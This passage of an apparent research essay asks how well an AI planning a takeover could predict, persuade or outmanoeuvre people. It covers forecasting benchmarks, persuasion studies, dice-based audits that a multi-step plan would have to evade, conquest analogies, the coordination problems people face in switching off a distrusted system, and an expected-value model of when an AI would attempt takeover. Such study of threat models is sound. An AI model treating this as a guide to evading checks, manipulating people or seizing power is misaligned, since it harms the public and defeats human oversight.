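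Keeping a forecast private avoids most of the problems that come with making it public. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones. An AI that privately predicts that an official will accept a bribe doesn't make her less likely to accept it. The reactions Morgenstern described therefore offer little protection against a planner that keeps its forecasts to itself.

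But a planner has to act on its predictions, and people can see some of what it does. If a stranger offers the official exactly the sum she owes, she may wonder how he knows about her debts. In the earlier example, a planner that needed one of five people to agree had an 83 per cent chance of success if refusals did no harm. If it approaches them one at a time, and the first to refuse warns the others that something odd is going on, each remaining person's chance of agreeing might fall from 30 to 10 per cent. The planner's chance of success would then be 54 per cent, even if nobody reports anything.

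Suspicion may sometimes make people easier to predict than they ordinarily are, because frightened people may all do the same thing, such as changing their passwords or staying at home. An AI's plan might even work better if people became suspicious of one another. But if the AI has no data on how people react to such a threat, its old data may be misleading for the reason Lucas gave.

People can also use randomness deliberately, and they can get it from dice instead of their own heads. Suppose a company rolls dice to choose a tenth of an AI system's actions for a thorough check, and the check always detects wrongdoing. The system may know how the company chooses and still not know which actions will be checked. A plan with ten detectable steps would escape notice about 35 per cent of the time, and one with 44 steps about 1 per cent of the time. The company doesn't need to predict what the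 AI will do, but the method works only if the AI can't find out the results of the dice before it acts.

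## How well can events that depend on many people be forecast?

Events are harder to forecast than averages partly because people copy one another. If the first few customers happen to choose one of two identical cafés, passers-by see that it is busier and go in too. By nine o'clock one café may be full and the other empty, and nobody could have predicted at lunchtime which one would fill up.

### The same songs in separate worlds

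Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested this with music. They built a website where 14,341 people could listen to songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same 48 songs and no downloads, so differences between the worlds came from chance and copying, not from the music.

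Stronger social influence widened the hits' lead over the other songs and made it harder to predict which songs would become hits. Salganik and colleagues judged each song's quality by the choices of visitors who saw no download counts. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but that any other result was possible. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th of the 48 songs in quality, but came first in one world and 40th in another.

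A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose two songs start with one download each, and every visitor picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first visitor is equally likely to pick either. If she picks song A, that song then has two of the three downloads, so the second visitor picks it with probability two thirds. After a thousand visitors, every possible split between the songs is equally likely, and there is a 20 per cent chance that one of them has over 90 per cent of the downloads.

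If the thousand visitors chose by tossing coins instead, song A's share would typically differ from half by less than 2 percentage points. When they copy one another, it typically differs by 29 points, and adding more visitors doesn't reduce that. In the formula for crowds, ρ (the correlation between any two people's choices) is then one third, even though the songs are equally good and no outside event affects everyone.

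The result soon becomes predictable, though. If 16 of the first 20 visitors pick song A, its final share will typically be within 9 points of 77 per cent. A forecaster can therefore do far better by waiting for those first choices, and better still by faking them. Nine false downloads for song A at the start would raise its expected share to 91 per cent. Real listeners don't copy each other this closely. If some ignore the counts, the shares drift back towards what people's own tastes would produce, though that can take a very long time.

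### What human forecasters manage

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over roughly two decades and published the results in 2005. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Their accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead, and was close to chance at about five years.

Tetlock later helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in an American intelligence agency's contest and identified the superforecasters whom Sotala cites. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found a larger lead than Sotala reports, with superforecasters as reliable 300 days ahead as regular forecasters were 60 days ahead. On either estimate, some people can forecast much further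 ahead than others, though everyone becomes less accurate as the time span grows.

Knowing a subject may help about as much as being good at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict risks to humanity. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

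Social change is harder to forecast because it involves a whole society. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann and colleagues (2023) asked teams of social scientists to predict monthly figures for a year ahead on subjects including life satisfaction, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias in the United States. Eighty-six teams took part in the first round and 120 in the second. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the pooled guesses of 802 members of the public. The more accurate teams tended to know the subject, rely on past data and use simpler models.

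One of the simple models was a random walk, which forecasts that the next figure will equal the latest one. It is hard to beat when changes are random. If the price of oil typically moves by 2 per cent a day, and each day's move is independent of the others, a random-walk forecast will typically be wrong by about 4.5 per cent after five trading days and about 32 per cent after 250. The error grows with the square root of time, which is much slower than in a chaotic system, but a more intelligent forecaster could not reduce it.

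### The machines draw level

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, holds a contest called the Metaculus Cup each season. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The questions covered about four months. Jeffrey Liang built the winning program in under 150 hours, and it beat entries from four startups that had raised over $15 million between them.

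Entrants in the Cup score by being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which favours those, such as AIs, with plenty of time to answer every question early. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows that a placing in the Cup can be misleading. In summer 2025, a bot built by Metaculus came 37th of 551, but it beat only 14 of the other 50 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares results like these to exhibition matches.

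Metaculus also runs a stricter test, FutureEval. Ten professional forecasters and a large number of bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it chooses by their results on other questions. To score the bots, it divides the probability they gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 50 per cent and the bots gave it 41, the bots would score about −20.

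| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead in the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance. But four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring.

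Metaculus reports that in the spring season, the professionals and the bots answered the same 99 questions about events between January and May. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of them, but the bots won by larger margins when they won. The bots were ahead on numerical questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. These groups of questions are small, so the pattern may not last.

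### How much of it is the crowd's judgement?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a live benchmark called ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people have already bet on or estimated the answer.

By October 2025 the best language models had passed the median member of the public, who ranked 22nd on the ForecastBench leaderboard. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

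The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered the questions once. Only 57 of their market questions have since been resolved. AI systems have answered later questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty and admits that the comparison grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally do well by discussing questions and revising their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection seems fair.

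On the market questions, both the people and the AI systems could see the market's price for each question, which is the crowd's probability estimate. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged. The scale is the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score.

| Forecaster, market questions only | Brier Index, August 2026 |
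|---|---|
| Always says 50 per cent | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the test models did little better than a constant forecast of 50 per cent. Even when they were given the price, they scored worse than the price itself. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None clearly beat it after he corrected for the number of tests, and Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

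These results matter because an AI planning in secret couldn't rely on a crowd's forecasts. No betting market exists, for example, on whether a particular official will take a bribe. FutureEval gives better evidence of the best systems' own ability, since they matched the professionals without seeing their forecasts. They could still have found related market prices elsewhere, and nobody has measured how much that helped.

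### Weeks, months and years

Dominus compared the price that forecasters saw on 3,175 questions with the price ten days later, when their forecasts were due. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084, so ten days of news removed about 9 per cent of the error. Half of the questions were nearly settled, with a price within 5 points of 0 or 100 per cent.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest time spans. The Cup and FutureEval cover a few months, and AI systems have almost no track record beyond that. In five minutes, a FutureSearch system estimated for the blog Astral Codex Ten that respiratory infections in the United States had a 7 per cent chance of halving by 2040. It gave sensible reasons, such as the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, but nobody can score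 the forecast for many years.

Forecasters also do worse when the past is a poor guide. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, which works badly when a trend is about to produce something new. Some experts reply that AI's abilities rise together, so the underestimates may be one big mistake instead of many. An AI planning something unprecedented would also find the past a poor guide.

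### Is the rest just chance?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that most of the error remaining in trained people's forecasts is irreducible.

As of late 2026, nobody has disproved the claim that people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, because the bots have only roughly matched the professionals. But they were far behind just a year earlier. If people are near the limit, the bots should now stop improving. Two seasons of near-ties are consistent with that, but also with steady improvement that happens to be passing the human level. The next year or two of FutureEval should help settle which explanation is right.

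A 2010 study offers some evidence that the limit on forecasting is low. It found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 per cent on sports results and 6 per cent on cinema takings. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* answers that organisers design sport to be unpredictable, with rules to keep the teams evenly matched. The markets' lead on sport, though small, was also half as large as the benefit of knowing how good the two teams were.

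A forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.25. The professionals on Metaculus have improved on that by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions. The corresponding gain in the sports study was 0.04. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thinks it about 70 per cent likely that AI systems will go far beyond the best people. Using rough analogies, he puts their limit at 56 or 65 on a scale where the professionals score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. He admits that these are guesses.

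Some trained people keep beating others, which is a better reason to doubt that trained people have reached the limit of what can be forecast. On their 57 market questions, the superforecasters had a better Brier score (0.083) than the market (0.100), which had experts and real money in it. So the market's forecasts didn't reflect everything people could know, but these figures don't show how much better than the superforecasters anyone could do.

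The limit also depends on what information the forecaster has. Everyone in these contests works mainly from public sources. An AI that could read a government's internal messages might predict its decisions much better than any superforecaster, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasts based on the news.

Even an AI that never forecasts better than humans could make many more forecasts. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A planner with a thousand small decisions could get a good forecast for each.

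### Does intelligence matter less further ahead?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that a planner can use detailed predictions for short-term goals, but that for long-term goals nobody can do better than follow rules of thumb, which take less skill. As evidence they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that an AI running a company might have no long-term advantage over a human chief executive who uses AI advisers for short-term tasks.

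AI Impacts accepts part of this but replies that finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to apply them are difficult, so the best possible performance may still take great skill. In an unpredictable setting, each extra bit of intelligence brings less benefit. If chief executives also need charm, and few people have plenty of both, companies will accept less intelligence to get more charm. That would explain the Swedish figures even if intelligence were still useful in the job.

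The data also don't measure how well people do these jobs once they get them. If hospitals choose doctors by exam results and voters choose mayors by speeches, doctors will be cleverer than mayors even if cleverness helps equally in both jobs. A fairer test would compare how well cleverer mayors and other mayors run their towns.

FutureEval gives some evidence that the returns over several months are well above zero, because the bots improved so much between 2025 and 2026. Not all of the improvement came from more intelligent models. Bots that Metaculus builds with a simple standard prompt had reached the top ten in earlier seasons, but none did in spring 2026, so the extra research steps that other builders add seem to matter more than before. Neither the Swedish data nor the tournaments show how fast the returns fall for plans that take years.

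### Forecasting the result of one's own action

Most questions in forecasting tournaments are about events that the forecaster's actions don't affect. Someone who predicts the oil price correctly has shown that they understand the oil market, but a planner needs to forecast what would happen after each action it might take.

Conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first, come closer to this. An example is how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the post. Experts interviewed for the post thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

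Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead someone deciding what to do. Suppose a company had a stake in 100 parliamentary votes and hired a lobbyist for half of them, mostly when it was already unpopular.

| | Lost with a lobbyist | Lost without one |
|---|---|---|
| Company unpopular | 28 of 40 (70%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Company popular | 1 of 10 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All votes | 29 of 50 (58%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

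An outsider who hears that the company has hired a lobbyist should put its chance of losing at 58 per cent. But if popularity is the only other thing that matters, hiring a lobbyist lowers the chance of losing by 10 points, whether the company is popular or not. A planner that wanted the company to win, and read the bottom row as the effect of hiring a lobbyist, would wrongly decide against hiring one.

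The remedy is to compare cases that are alike in everything else that matters. Ten relevant facts, each true or false, give 1,024 combinations. Nobody would ask a team of people to forecast them all, but an AI system could do it for fairly little money. At least one company already sells such a service. Astral Codex Ten reports no known study of how well it works, and the method fails if the planner leaves out a fact that matters, as popularity did in the bottom row.

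Testing such forecasts is hard because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can replay a saved game many times, with and without one change, and compare the range of outcomes. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the experiment may at least show how much less accurate AI systems are at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones.

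Language models already predict the average effect of a message fairly well in experiments, but most of those experiments stop before people can influence one another. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the popularity figures in an online music market, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular, and observed how 12,207 participants responded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the overall ranking did not stay reversed, partly because the very best songs recovered. Someone who rigged the chart could have predicted that most of the songs they promoted would rise, but would have been wrong to expect the best ones to stay at the bottom.

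## How much would a takeover plan depend on predicting people?

How much a planner must know about people depends on what it needs from them. A plan may need one particular engineer to agree to something, any willing person to help, or most people to carry on as usual. In principle, a plan could also work whatever people do.

### What a plan can ask of people

| What the plan needs | What the planner must predict | How people could stop it |
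|---|---|---|
| One named person's choice | How that person will respond | The person refuses or reports the request |
| Anyone's help | How many people would help, and how many would report it | Somebody reports it before anybody helps |
| Most people's inaction | How soon people would notice and act together | A few people notice and convince the rest |
| Nothing | How machines, materials and other AI systems will behave | They intervene after all |

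A plan that depends on one named person is risky, since the digital twins' predictions accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Predicting how many people in a large group would help is easier, if the planner has a base rate. A few determined objectors can end a plan that relies on people doing nothing, even though most people do nothing unusual on most days. Current models' predictions tend to omit such objectors.

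A plan that needed nothing from people would avoid these problems, but it is hard to see how an AI could start with one. AI systems run on computers that people own, power and repair. Until machines did all that work, people would have to help the AI or at least leave it running.

A planner can often choose which of these predictions to rely on. An AI that wanted money could ask one rich man for it, but the plan would depend heavily on his character. Or it could sell translations to ten thousand customers without knowing anything about any of them.

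### No rehearsal

The LessWrong essay *the bullseye framework my case against ai doom* argues that a takeover is too hard for an imperfect planner. All people and all complex software have flaws, so early AI systems probably will too. Developers remove the flaws that show up in a system's ordinary work, but no system can practise a takeover, so the flaws that would affect one are likely to remain.

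The essay also argues that every takeover plan would include steps that nobody can calculate in advance. The AI would have to learn them by trial and error, which would take time and produce mistakes that people might notice. This seems especially true of steps that involve people, because an AI can't test how a government would respond to a threat without making the threat, whereas it can test a computer program repeatedly in private.

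One commenter replies that an AI only has to be better than people in the ways that matter, not perfect. It may not need exact calculations either, since none were needed to predict that the moth would flee from the bat.

Parts of a takeover might resemble work an AI system had already done. Companies want AI systems that can plan, run large organisations and get people to cooperate. A system that did this work would learn a lot about how people respond to offers and requests, but much less about how they respond to an attack.

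Commenters also disagree about whether people who warn of catastrophe assume that an AI's plan would work the first time. One says that hardly anyone who worries about AI expects a plan with no experiments or corrections. Another replies that Yudkowsky must be assuming such a plan, because he predicts that everyone would die shortly after somebody built a too-powerful AI. A plan's first predictions matter more when it has less time.

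The deepest disagreement is over whether the cleverer side always wins. A critic of the essay argues that something smarter than people will eventually get its way, even if it takes a long time. The essay's author replies that a gorilla would easily beat Einstein in a cage fight. He thinks intelligence wins in the long run only if the cleverer side is given enough time, and people start with control of nearly everything. On this view, people's unpredictability protects them mainly by forcing an AI to make visible mistakes while they can still stop it.

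The protection would grow if people learned from each failure. Suppose twenty AI systems try to take over, one after another, and each has a 5 per cent chance of success. The overall chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent. If people improve their defences enough after each failure to halve the next system's chance, the overall chance falls to just under 10 per cent. But people also keep building more capable systems, and if these improved faster than the defences, the overall chance could be higher than 64 per cent.

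### Numbers and money

Another argument is that an AI wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to take over. Suppose a system could do any job a person can do from a computer, but no better. Training it would take far more computing power than running one copy. By one estimate, the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year, a workforce equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. If the copies worked together against people, they could earn money, do research and eventually rival humanity's resources.

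In its early stages, this scenario requires only that companies use AI wherever it is profitable. That is among the safest predictions about people, and it doesn't require a model of any particular manager. Predicting what people would do once they noticed a threat is much harder. The argument also assumes that the AI systems share the same aims and can rely on one another, which may be reasonable for copies of one system but is much less so for systems from rival companies.

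In a related thought experiment, an AI has superhuman intelligence and speed but can't improve itself or use any new technology. Its plan must also be simple enough for people to understand. It earns money, pays people to do things, prevents rival AIs from appearing and keeps gathering power until it controls everything that matters. The scenario's creator thinks people would obviously lose.

His readers were less sure. In a series of informal Twitter polls, 34 per cent thought the AI would probably succeed overall and 49 per cent thought it probably wouldn't. Few doubted that the AI could make money or hire people, which would require only some customers and some workers. The step most often doubted was preventing rivals, which 49 per cent thought would probably fail. That step depends most on what people do, because every company and government able to build a rival would have to refrain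 or fail.

Multiplying the answers for the ten steps would give the AI much worse odds than the respondents did. Roughly the same 30 per cent seem to have doubted each of the last five steps. As with the ten-step plans discussed earlier, the steps aren't independent, since an AI capable of one would probably be capable of several others.

### The conquistadors

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that a small force can sometimes conquer a much larger one with only a modest advantage and little prior knowledge. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and knew very little about the Aztec empire of several million people. Two years later he had taken its capital. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. By 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually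 with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannons.

These men can't have predicted their opponents in much detail. Kokotajlo credits their success to somewhat better technology and to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. They learned about local conflicts as they went and used them to find allies. For the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. He didn't need any particular city to join him, and some that did later left.

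Other steps did depend on particular people. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor because the emperor let him come close, and Pizarro survived because the emperor's army then held back. If the emperor or his army had acted differently, Pizarro's 168 men would probably not have been enough.

The main historical objection is that the American conquests were mostly due to disease. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed their emperor and his successor, and two of the emperor's sons then fought a civil war. A commenter cites estimates that smallpox killed 60 to 90 per cent of the Incas within a few years. He also points out that Europeans took until the late nineteenth century to conquer African peoples, who were immune to the diseases that devastated the Americas. An epidemic spreads without anyone's cooperation, so if he is right, the American conquests are weak evidence of what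 a small group can achieve through diplomacy.

Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that the Aztecs and Incas would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards after losing nine-tenths of their people. The commenter doubts that such a society would keep even a tenth of its strength, because nobody may be left to give orders. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests may require chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after reading three long history books. He doesn't explain in his note what in them persuaded him. He said in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that the reading hadn't changed his overall opinion.

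The conquests show that a planner can learn about people during a campaign instead of predicting them beforehand. But Cortés could survive a serious mistake. In 1520 the people of the capital rose against the Spaniards, who fled overnight with heavy losses, took shelter in another city and returned the following year with more allies. An AI might not get a second chance, because people who discovered its plan could switch it off.

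### People must predict one another too

Human unpredictability is also a problem for anyone who wants to stop an AI. The people who would have to fight back include companies that profit from the system, governments that distrust one another and millions of people who have heard nothing about it. The warning signs might be ambiguous, and shutting down a useful system would mean losing its benefits, so each of them would have to guess what the others would do.

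Suppose ten companies run the same AI system and have begun to distrust it. Switching it off will protect people only if at least eight companies do so, and a company that switches it off when too few others do loses business for nothing. If one manager thinks each of the other nine will switch it off with probability 0.6, independently of the rest, then by her estimate the chance that at least seven will is about 23 per cent, and she may well leave the system running. If she thinks the probability is 0.9 for each, the chance rises to about 95 per cent, even though the danger from the system is the same.

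People can build that confidence in ways a secret planner can't. They can discuss the danger openly, sign agreements and pass laws that punish anyone who breaks them. They might also react more strongly than pessimists expect, and some people cite the public alarm about AI after GPT-4's release as evidence. Pessimists answer that public opinion changes policy slowly, and that an AI could keep improving during years of political argument.

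### Can influence replace prediction?

A planner needs to know less about people's intentions if it can change those intentions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems persuade people. Across four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations with a person or an AI, without being told which. In the first three, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

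The AI systems moved people about 14 points further than a conversation about a neutral topic did. The human persuaders included leading competitive debaters and professional canvassers, who could win cash bonuses, but none of these groups matched the AI.

| Persuader | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 6.0 points smaller |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points smaller |
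| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 points smaller |
| AI held to human speed and message length | 4.2 points smaller |

The last row suggests that much of the AI's advantage comes from speed and volume. The unrestricted AI replied almost at once with nearly 300 words, while the elite debaters took about a minute and a half to send 54. Restricting the AI also cut the average number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Groups of persuaders who made more claims were generally more persuasive, and this association was about as strong for false claims as for true ones.

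Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why the number of claims might matter. One is that someone who hears more arguments is more likely to hear the one that appeals to them. Suppose one argument in twenty would persuade a given person, and the persuader doesn't know which. Twelve arguments chosen at random have a 46 per cent chance of including a persuasive one, and 37 arguments have an 85 per cent chance. If this is how the AI succeeded, it had less need to predict which argument would work because it made so many. The study's results don't distinguish this explanation from the others, such as people taking a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case.

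The fourth experiment measured how much of a real £1 bonus participants gave to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. In the experiment, the AI clearly outperformed trained canvassers. But giving away part of £1 costs little, and many people are glad to give to charity, whereas a guard who opens a door for a stranger could lose his job. The experiment therefore casts some doubt on the prediction without refuting it. The prediction is also less reassuring when a planner can pay people, because a well-paid helper may be acting in his own interest.

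The effects faded. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. This fading would matter little to a planner that needed a single decision, but one that needed millions of people to stay persuaded would have to keep talking to them. It would also need their attention. The effects on policy views came from conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, with people who were paid to take part.

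### Does it help to know the person?

Detailed models of individuals would matter more if tailoring messages to each reader made them much more persuasive. *Tailored Truths* (2025) describes three studies with conflicting results on this. Salvi and colleagues found that language models were about 80 per cent more persuasive in debates when given their opponents' demographic details. Tappin and colleagues found that using a few such details to choose each person's message was 70 per cent more effective than sending everyone the single best message. But Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's messages were equally persuasive whether or not it tailored them.

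Later work hasn't settled the matter. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports tests of three kinds of personalisation: telling models what each person thought and why, training models on data about the participants, and using such data to select the most persuasive reply. The gains were small compared with those from using larger models or training them further to persuade. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 did about as well as political campaign professionals and matching messages to types of people brought only limited average gains.

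Until recently, there was little research on whether tailoring messages makes them more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly used personalisation. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports a result in favour of tailoring. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) finds that studies still disagree. Some show an advantage for tailored messages, while other large ones show little gain over a strong general message.

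Tailoring can also backfire if the persuader is wrong about the reader. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that personalised donation appeals beat general ones in one study but not in another, and that appeals with wrong personal details consistently did worse. Suppose a general appeal persuades 30 people in 100, a correctly tailored one 36 and a wrongly tailored one 24. Tailoring then helps only if the persuader is right about people more than half the time.

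The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that one approach can work on many kinds of people. The AI's advantage held in 45 of 49 subgroups. In most of their conversations, the human persuaders relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

But a persuader can also learn about people while talking to them, as a con artist does, and this may be more useful than a file of personal details. Tailoring could also help a lot with a few people even if the average gain is small. Detailed models of individuals seem to add little for a planner that wants to persuade a large group, but they could still matter to one that needs a particular person's cooperation and can ask only once.

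### Would it try?

An AI might have a workable plan and still decide against it. If it chose rationally, it would compare trying to take over with the best it could achieve by cooperating. Let S be the value it places on success, F the value of failure and B the value of its best peaceful alternative. If p is its estimate of the chance of success, it should try only if

pS + (1 − p)F > B

or, put another way, if p is greater than (B − F)/(S − F).

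| Success | Failure | Peaceful alternative | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| 100 | −100 | 60 | 80% |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10% |

Classic arguments about AI risk often assume that an AI could take over easily and in many different ways. The probability of success, p, is then close to 1, and almost any benefit from taking over would be enough to tempt the AI. If success is far from certain, the other numbers matter much more. Any reluctance to lie or harm people also matters more, because it makes plans that depend on such acts less attractive. Unpredictable people may therefore deter an AI by making it doubt its chances, even if they couldn't actually stop its plan.

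Doubt about success doesn't deter every system. An AI that expected to be replaced soon by a more powerful one with different aims would have little to gain from cooperating, as in the last row of the table. It might attempt a takeover that would probably fail, because waiting looked worse. Other systems might seek only somewhat more freedom or money instead of a takeover, and would lose less if they failed.

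The AI's estimate of its chances may also be wrong. Suppose a hundred systems each have a 10 per cent chance of success, and each would try only if it believed its chance was above 60 per cent. Systems that judge their chance correctly do nothing, so every attempt comes from a system that has badly overestimated its chance. If ten systems make that mistake and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent.

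One commenter on the LessWrong essay doubts that many systems would be clever enough to attempt a takeover but not clever enough to see that it would fail. An AI could still make that mistake if its simulations left out rare objectors. People might learn from its failure, but the attempt could do great harm first. In the essay's example of a failed attempt that could lead to better defences, an AI kills ten million people before anyone stops it.
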